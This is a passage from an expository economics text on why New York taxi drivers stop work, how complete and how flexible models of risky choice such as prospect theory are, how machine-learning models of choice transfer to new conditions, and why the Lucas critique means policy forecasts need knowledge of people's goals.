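These results don't rule out a smaller role for income. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) re-examined when drivers stop work, using data on every New York cab fare in 2013, from more than 37,000 drivers. They argue that earlier models assumed too simple a relationship between hours worked and the decision to stop. Fitting such models to simulated drivers who ignored their income could produce a false income effect in either direction. Thakral and Tô therefore allowed the pattern of stopping over a shift to differ between drivers, and compared trips that ended at nearly the same point in the shift.

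After 8.5 hours of work, a driver had a 13.2% chance of stopping at the end of a trip. If he had earned 10% more than usual by then, or about $26 extra, the chance rose to 13.6%. The effect depended heavily on when he earned the extra $26, with the chance rising to about 14.6% if he earned it during the eighth hour but changing little or not at all if he earned it in the first four hours.

A fixed target can't explain this, because $26 brings a driver equally close to $240 whenever he earns it. Thakral and Tô propose a reference level that catches up with events:

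new reference = θ × old reference + (1 − θ) × what he now expects to make that day.

If θ is 1, the reference level stays the same throughout the shift, so the driver has a fixed target. If θ is 0, it adjusts immediately, so he is never ahead or behind and behaves like a standard driver. A value in between fits the data best, with the reference level making up about 40% of a surprise within an hour and 90% within four. If a lucky airport fare puts him $30 ahead of his expectations, his reference level rises by $12 over the next hour, so he then feels $18 ahead. After four hours he feels only $3 ahead.

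There is now strong evidence that New York's drivers do not generally work to a fixed daily target. They mostly work longer when the whole market is good. There is also good evidence that a driver who has just had a good hour is slightly more likely to go home than one who hasn't. These findings are compatible because Farber's elasticity compares whole days, and on a good day a driver can expect more good fares. Thakral and Tô try to hold the driver's prospects constant. Results elsewhere are mixed. Thakral and Tô's review includes a negative elasticity for Singapore and a positive one for Stockholm.

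### Why a driver might stop early

Suppose a driver has an excellent hour and goes home early. He may hate falling short of his usual daily income and care much less about earning more once he has reached it. He may care about his income over the whole year but mistakenly judge each day in isolation. He may believe that demand is about to fall. Or he may be too tired to go on, or have to return the cab. As with the commuter who took the lake road, the cause could lie in his goal, decision procedure, beliefs or constraints.

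Researchers can test whether some constraints explain the effect of recent earnings. If the need to return the cab caused it, the effect should be weaker among drivers with more freedom over their hours, but Thakral and Tô found that it was stronger among drivers whose hours varied more. It was also stronger among owner-drivers, who had enough wealth or credit to buy a licence for their cab and so were unlikely to be working just until they had enough cash for the day.

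Cash needs may matter more for poorer workers. Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya and found that many treated the cash they needed that day as a target. *The Daily Grind*, another study of Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers, found that they became suddenly more likely to quit for the day once they had earned that amount. The researchers also gave some drivers cash at random. A driver who works only because he needs cash should go home earlier if he is given some, but the payments had no effect on how much the drivers worked. This suggests that the target applied to the money they earned that day rather than the cash they had.

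Fatigue is harder to rule out. A driver who earned more in the last hour may have worked harder, and may stop because he is tired. Thakral and Tô used the speed of nearby cabs to isolate earnings that came from light traffic, and recent earnings still had a strong effect on the decision to stop. The effect was also similar at different points between 5.5 and 11 hours into the shift, whereas they would expect fatigue to make it stronger late in the shift.

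But tiredness can create the same pattern by affecting which drivers are still at work. Suppose half of the drivers are tired and half are fresh. The tired ones all go home after a poor hour, but keep working after a good one because the money is worth it. In the next hour, any tired driver still working has a 40% chance of stopping, and a fresh one has a 10% chance. So 10% of the remaining drivers stop if the previous hour was poor, because only fresh drivers are left, compared with 25% if it was good and both groups are still working. The good hour seems to make drivers quit, although none of them has a target. Allowing for lasting differences between drivers doesn't solve this, because the same driver can be tired on Monday and fresh on Tuesday. Using traffic speed doesn't solve it either, because light traffic also keeps tired drivers on the road. To avoid the problem, researchers would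 need a measure of tiredness, or an experiment that gave drivers unexpected extra fares at random and counted everyone who was working at the time.

The evidence about drivers' beliefs is indirect. Thakral and Tô found that high earnings in one hour tend to precede high earnings in the next, so a driver who knew the market would have no reason to expect a slump after a good hour. They also found that a good day didn't predict a better next day, so he wouldn't have that reason to stop early and save his energy. But these findings are about demand, and a driver may still believe that a slow hour will follow a good one. An observer can't tell from his trips alone whether he holds that belief or dislikes falling short of an earnings target. The observer could ask him what he expects to earn in the next hour, or put a reliable forecast on the meter and see whether he still goes home.

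Even if all these explanations fail, the driver's daily target may be either a goal or a mistake. In Farber's data, the elasticity for new drivers rose from about 0.3 in their second week to about 0.7 in their third year. It also rose among drivers who stayed in the job, so the increase didn't come from unresponsive drivers quitting. Drivers seem to learn to work longer on good days, which suggests that some of their early behaviour was a mistake. However, Thakral and Tô found that recent earnings affected new drivers no more than experienced ones. The small effect that remains could therefore be a lasting preference, or a mistake that experience doesn't correct. A driver who wants to reach his usual income every day could stop after exactly the same trips as one who forgets that he can also earn tomorrow.

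Researchers can't identify every part of the preference even if they accept that it is one. In Thakral and Tô's model, η is the weight a driver puts on gains and losses, and λ is how much worse a loss feels than an equal gain. A dollar below the reference level then matters to him

1 + (λ − 1)η

times as much as a dollar above it, and his decisions depend only on this ratio. If it is 1.5, he may give gains and losses a weight of 1 and feel losses 1.5 times as strongly, or give them a weight of 0.5 and feel losses twice as strongly.

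### What a fare rise would do

The explanations lead to different predictions if hourly earnings rise by 10%, as the table shows. The figure for a driver who has no target and gets a one-day rise uses Farber's elasticity of 0.59.

| Why he stops when he does | Unexpected rise for one day | Permanent rise |
|---|---|---|
| He weighs pay against effort, with no target | 6% more hours | More or fewer, since he is also richer |
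| He has a fixed target, as a goal or by mistake | 9% fewer hours | 9% fewer hours |
| He has a target that follows his expectations | May stop sooner after a good hour | Like a driver with no target, once he expects the higher pay |
| He thinks good spells end quickly | May stop sooner after a good hour | Depends on whether he believes the rise will last |
| He has to return the cab | Little change | May start earlier or look for a different lease |

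According to Farber, research on the permanent fare increases of 1996 and 2004 found an elasticity of −0.2, which would mean about 2% fewer hours after a 10% rise. That drop is much smaller than a fixed income target implies. But it doesn't show whether the drivers had targets that adjusted or no targets at all, because in both cases they could use some of the extra income to take time off.

A city that wants more cabs in the rain may have to act before economists agree on the explanation. Farber calculates that if the elasticity of drivers' hours with respect to hourly earnings is 0.5, a 14.2% surcharge would offset the 7.1% fall in the number of cabs when it rains. If drivers had fixed earnings targets, the same surcharge would reduce their hours by about 12% and make the shortage worse. His finding that drivers work more when hourly earnings are higher is enough to favour the surcharge,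 whatever their motives. The calculation assumes that hourly earnings rise by as much as the fare, which won't happen if the higher price puts off many passengers.

The reason a driver stops matters more for advising him than for forecasting his hours, because only advice has to separate his goals from his mistakes. If he judges each day in isolation by mistake, he would gain from working longer on good days and going home early on bad ones, like the man who made $480 in 14 hours instead of 18. If he thinks that good spells never last, he needs figures on passenger demand. If he has to return the cab at five, he needs a different lease. If falling short of his daily target really spoils his evening, the extra hours he works on slow days may be worth it to him.

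A target can also help a driver resist the temptation to quit early. Dupas and Robinson suggest that the Kenyan drivers feel this temptation because pedalling passengers around is exhausting, and that some use the rule "earn enough for today's needs" to keep themselves going. If an adviser persuaded such a driver to drop his target and stop whenever business was slow, the driver might soon stop early on good days as well.

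## How well models of choice predict, in familiar and in new conditions

Friedman wanted economists to judge theories by their predictions. To compare theories of choice this way, we need to know how well anyone could have predicted with the same information, because the size of a model's errors alone doesn't show how good its predictions are. Being right 55% of the time is very good when forecasting whether a share will rise, but would be very bad when predicting the positions of the planets.

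### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a model's completeness as the share of the achievable reduction in error that it attains:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

Suppose three people say they value a 50% chance of £20 as much as a guaranteed £6, £8 and £10 respectively. These guaranteed sums are called their certainty equivalents. A model that uses only the prize and the odds has to make the same prediction for all three people. The model predicts £9, and the naive forecast is the average payout, £10.

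| Prediction | Squared errors | Average | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 (naive) | 16, 4, 0 | 6.67 | 0% |
| £9 (model) | 9, 1, 1 | 3.67 | 75% |
| £8 (best achievable) | 4, 0, 4 | 2.67 | 100% |

The model is wrong about everybody, but it makes three-quarters of the improvement that is possible without knowing anything about the individuals.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who gave certainty equivalents for 50 gambles, half of them over losses. They estimated the best achievable error by using the average answer to each gamble in one part of the data to predict the rest. The naive error was 103.81 and the best achievable error was 65.58. Expected utility had an error of 99.67, a reduction of 4.14 out of a possible 38.23, so it was 11% complete. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, had an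 error of 67.38 and was 95% complete.

Prospect theory keeps a utility function for money, here z^α for a gain of z, but replaces the probability p of the larger prize with a weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

One of the Zurich gambles shows why this helps. It offered a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs and otherwise nothing, so it paid 19 francs on average. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler 2026) reports that the students' average answer was 15.16 francs. Expected utility with the same kind of utility function can produce this answer only if α is about 0.19, but somebody with that α would value an even chance of 20 francs at less than half a franc. Prospect theory can produce the answer while keeping utility proportional to money, by giving the 95% chance a weight of about 0.76.

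Even so, prospect theory's typical error was about 8.2 francs, against 8.1 for the best achievable forecast. The students' answers differed, so a forecaster would need to know something about each student to do much better, such as their answers to other gambles.

A model can also be much more complete in some situations than in others. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play a game the first time they see it. It predicted that a player would choose the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who moves at random. This assumes that players want a high payoff and have a crude belief about other people. In 175 games where that action was much better than the next best, the model was wrong 28% of the time and the best achievable forecast was wrong 27% of the time, so the model was 97% complete. In another 161 games, the players could have earned considerably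 more between them by choosing actions that players who reason this way would not choose. In those games the model was wrong 44% of the time, the best achievable forecast was wrong 34% of the time, and completeness fell to 67%. Some players may have been hoping to cooperate, although their choices alone don't show this.

Completeness also depends on which naive forecast is used. For the Zurich gambles over gains, the prediction errors Einsiedler reports imply that expected utility is 62% complete if the naive forecast is halfway between the two prizes, but only 24% complete if it is the average payout. Prospect theory is at least 95% complete with either forecast.

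### How much a theory excludes

A theory of goals can achieve high completeness by fitting almost anything. In the extreme case, a utility function that gives an agent a point for whatever it does fits every record of behaviour perfectly.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test for this by fitting a model to invented data. They generated random answers to the 25 Zurich gambles over gains. Each answer had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a gamble with better prizes or better odds could never get a lower value. They then fitted the model to these answers as closely as they could and divided its remaining error by the error of the naive forecast, the average payout. The model's restrictiveness is the average of this ratio over 100 invented data sets. It is 0 if the model can fit any answers that meet the two conditions, and 1 if the model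 never improves on the naive forecast.

Subtracting restrictiveness from 1 gives the model's average completeness on invented data, which we can compare with its completeness on the real answers:

| What the model can adjust | Real answers | Invented answers | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of money and both weighting parameters (prospect theory) | 95% | 71% | 0.29 |
| Both weighting parameters | 91% | 51% | 0.49 |
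| Utility of money and one weighting parameter | 84% | 57% | 0.43 |
| Utility of money only (expected utility) | 18% | 19% | 0.81 |

Prospect theory's 95% is less impressive given that it would also score 71% on made-up answers. Counting its adjustable parameters would not have shown how flexible it is, because it has only three. Selten's measure of predictive success would not have shown this either, because it counts the data sets that a theory fits exactly. Such a formula fits hardly any data set exactly but comes close to most of them.

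Expected utility rules out much more, but it fits the Zurich students no better than it fits random answers. Most of prospect theory's success comes from how it treats probabilities. It still achieves 91% when the utility of money is fixed at one unit per franc and only the two weighting parameters are fitted.

This makes it hard to say what we have learned about people's goals from prospect theory. When a student gives a 95% chance a weight of 0.76, the cause could lie in her beliefs, her decision procedure or her goal. She may misjudge how likely 95% is, combine probabilities and prizes badly, or hate the thought of being the unlucky one in twenty.

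The restrictiveness figures depend on how researchers generate the random answers. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly changed how they drew these answers, prospect theory's restrictiveness varied between 0.17 and 0.41. On a set of gambles with three possible outcomes, it was 0.50. Prospect theory is therefore less flexible when the gambles are more complicated, but it was still much more flexible than the models of games they tested.

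### Predicting before fitting

These scores come from models whose parameters the researchers fitted to other answers from the same experiment. Anyone predicting a new experiment has only the parameters that earlier studies reported. Einsiedler therefore drew parameter values at random from the range the literature suggests, without fitting anything to the Zurich data, and averaged the scores of the resulting predictions. A negative score means the predictions were worse than the naive forecast, which was halfway between the prizes.

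| | Fitted, gains | Published parameters, gains | Published parameters, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 97% | 64% | −29% |
| Expected utility | 62% | 52% | −51% |

Over gains and losses together, prospect theory with published parameters scored 17%. Predicting that people value a gamble at its average payout, which requires no parameters, scored 44%. Fitting the loss gambles required an exponent α of about 1.4, mainly because of the two largest gambles. A value that high was very unlikely given the published estimates.

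The method penalises uncertain theories heavily because it scores each draw of parameter values separately, whereas a sensible forecaster would average the predictions first. When Einsiedler drew prospect theory's parameters evenly from their whole permitted range, the average score on gains was −50%, but the averaged prediction was 81% complete. The comparison rests on one group of 179 students, but it shows how much of a theory's predictive content can lie in its parameter values. Prospect theory's formula excludes little by itself, and most of what it allows is excluded by the published parameter estimates. These estimates are auxiliary assumptions in Simon's sense, and the ones for gains did not carry over to losses even for the same people.

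### Letting a computer find the theory

With enough data, researchers can use a computer to search for a theory as well as its parameters. Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. They expressed theories of choice as neural networks, so that a computer could gradually adjust a theory's form to reduce its errors. The search reproduced earlier theorists' discoveries and yielded a more accurate model that kept the main insights of older theories.

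Prospect theory's 95% in Zurich is consistent with this. That score left little room for improvement on the 50 two-outcome gambles, but a larger and more varied set can expose mistakes that those 50 did not.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fitted a language model to people's behaviour in psychological experiments that went beyond gambles, and they call the result a foundation model of human cognition. Critics have called it a model without a theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is about the limits of prediction as explanation in cognitive science.

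This objection is serious for anyone trying to infer goals. A network can predict a person's next choice from her earlier ones without representing what she wants separately from what she believes or how she reasons. In that respect it resembles the indifferent planner, which reproduces a policy whatever the reward. Such a network could presumably also learn to predict people with different goals, so its accuracy would be weak evidence about our goals. The objection matters less to a forecaster, who mainly needs to know whether the model will still predict well when the experiment changes.

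### New people and new gambles

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, measured how well models of risky choice predict when conditions change. They collected certainty equivalents from 44 groups of subjects in 14 papers, and compared expected utility and prospect theory with two "black boxes", flexible machine-learning methods that contain no economic theory. One was a random forest, which sorts gambles into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, predicts the average certainty equivalent in each group, and averages the predictions from many such sortings.

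When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same group of subjects, both black boxes predicted better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. Prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times the random forest's.

They then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the smallest error any model achieved when fitted to the second group itself. For 90% of the pairs of groups, this ratio lay between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory and between 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest's best results matched those of prospect theory, but its worst results were much worse.

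The black boxes did badly mainly when the gambles changed, rather than the people. Thirty of the groups came from a study that used almost the same 27 gambles in 30 countries, and among these groups the black boxes and the economic models had about the same errors when transferred. The black boxes did especially badly if the original gambles had been too alike. In three groups, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the odds varied. When one of these was the training group, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for other training groups.

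A simple case based on one of theirs shows what goes wrong. Suppose the only observation is that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. An economist can fit this with the utility function z^0.576. A sorting method with a single observation can only predict $3 for everything. If new people value the same gamble at $4, both predictions are wrong by $1. But suppose the next gamble pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The utility function predicts about $10.90, while the sorting method still predicts $3. (Andrews and colleagues give $10.80 for expected utility, but the parameter they report doesn't fit the first gamble.)

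Anyone who prefers more money to less would value a gamble that pays at least $10 at more than $3, so a model needs very little economics to improve on a prediction of $3. Expected utility and prospect theory both assume this preference, whereas the black-box models have to learn it from examples. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the economic models' advantage comes from their detailed account of risk and how much comes from this assumption.

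More varied training data would also narrow the gap. When Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three groups instead of one, the black boxes' disadvantage shrank.

### Marschak's point

In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak argued that how much an economist needs to know depends on the decision the forecast will inform. If the conditions that produced the past data will continue, a rule that summarises those data is enough. If someone is going to change those conditions, the economist may need to know the underlying structure, including what people want and what constrains them.

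Suppose a ferry company has no rivals, and carrying an extra passenger costs it nothing. At a fare of £p, it carries 100 − p passengers a day. The government takes £t of every fare, so the company keeps £(p − t)(100 − p) a day, which is largest when p = 50 + t/2.

| Tax | Fare | Passengers | Daily tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 a ticket | £55 | 45 | £450 |
| £20 a ticket | £60 | 40 | £800 |
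| £30 a ticket | £65 | 35 | £1,050 |
| £50 a ticket | £75 | 25 | £1,250 |
| Half of the company's profits | £50 | 50 | £1,250 |

If the tax has always been £10 and will stay there, an official can forecast tomorrow's revenue from yesterday's without knowing anything about the company or its passengers. But if she assumes that the same 45 passengers will travel when the tax is £50, she will expect £2,250 and collect £1,250.

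Now suppose the government has already tried taxes of £10, £20 and £30, and the official sees that the company loses one passenger for every £2 of tax. If she assumes the same rate up to £50, she correctly predicts 25 passengers, still without knowing the company's goal. She is guessing that ferry traffic will keep falling at that rate above £30, which could have been wrong, but she doesn't need to guess anyone's goals.

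She can't use a line fitted to the ticket taxes to work out what happens if the government takes half of the profits instead. To predict that, she needs to know that the company wants to keep as much profit as it can. Halving the profit from every fare doesn't change which fare is the most profitable, so the company will charge £50, as it would without any tax. The government raises as much as it would from the £50 ticket tax, and twice as many people travel. She can still use the old fares and passenger numbers to estimate how demand depends on price, but she has to assume the goal and then check that it fits the fares the company has charged.

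### The Lucas critique

In Marschak's example, the tax changes what the company gets from each fare. The Lucas critique is that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, and it also applies to policies that change what people expect.

Suppose a government has made several permanent tax cuts. Each time a household's tax bill fell by £1,000 a year, its spending rose by the same amount. The record perfectly fits the rule "people spend every pound of a tax cut". The government now plans a one-off rebate of £1,000 and uses the rule to forecast an extra £1,000 of spending this year.

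A household that wants to spread its spending evenly over the next 20 years, and earns no interest on savings, will spend only £50 of the rebate this year. It had the same goal when it spent all of the earlier tax cuts, but then it expected another £1,000 every year, and it knows that the rebate won't be repeated.

The economist needs to know more than this goal to forecast spending for the whole country. Some households have no savings, can't borrow, and have been putting off things they need, so they may spend the full £1,000 at once. If four households in ten do this and the rest spend £50, average spending will rise by 0.4 × £1,000 + 0.6 × £50 = £430. The forecast therefore depends on households' beliefs and constraints as well as their goals, and an economist who gets any of these wrong could predict less accurately than the crude rule.

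Lucas showed when an economist needs to know the structure, but the economist may not be able to infer it from the record of past choices. In the earlier example, the 73% of 64-year-olds who stayed in work may have liked the work and ignored the future, or they may have stayed because another year would improve their pensions.

Suppose the government abolishes the pension improvement. If workers had ignored it, 73% will still stay. If they had taken it into account, retirement is now better by 0.8 units, so only 1/(1 + e^0.8) = 31% will stay. The two explanations predicted the old behaviour equally well, but their predictions of the new behaviour differ by 42 percentage points.

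Economists do make forecasts of this kind. Andrews and colleagues cite Daniel McFadden's forecast of demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system, and a later forecast of families' school choices under a reform in Boston. They point out that their method can't measure how reliable such forecasts are by treating the years before and after a reform as two ordinary groups, because the reform makes the two periods systematically different. The method would need a collection of similar reforms, each with a forecast and an outcome.

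### When the goal is worth knowing

A record of past behaviour is enough to predict what people will do when it already covers the kind of change that is coming and people's expectations will stay much the same. A taxi company can predict how many drivers will work next Tuesday by looking at other Tuesdays. If the record is large and varied, a black-box model may predict slightly better than a theory of what people want.

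Knowing people's goals becomes useful when they face options or incentives that aren't in the record of past behaviour. A rough idea of the goal is often enough. An economist who assumes that people prefer more money to less can predict that they won't value a gamble below its smallest prize, and one who assumes that a company wants profit can predict how it will respond to a profits tax. A precise utility function is useful only if the economist also knows enough about beliefs and constraints to apply it. Bellot and colleagues show that even an agent with a known goal and good information can be unpredictable in a new environment.

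A government can sometimes avoid the problem by testing a policy on a small scale. If it abolished the pension improvement in one region for people who had not yet retired, it would soon see whether nearer 73% or 31% of them stayed in work. It could then forecast the national effect without working out whether people stay because they like their jobs. But the workers would have to believe that the change was permanent. If they thought the government might restore the improvement after the trial, some would stay on hoping to collect it, and the trial would overstate how many would keep working under the real policy.
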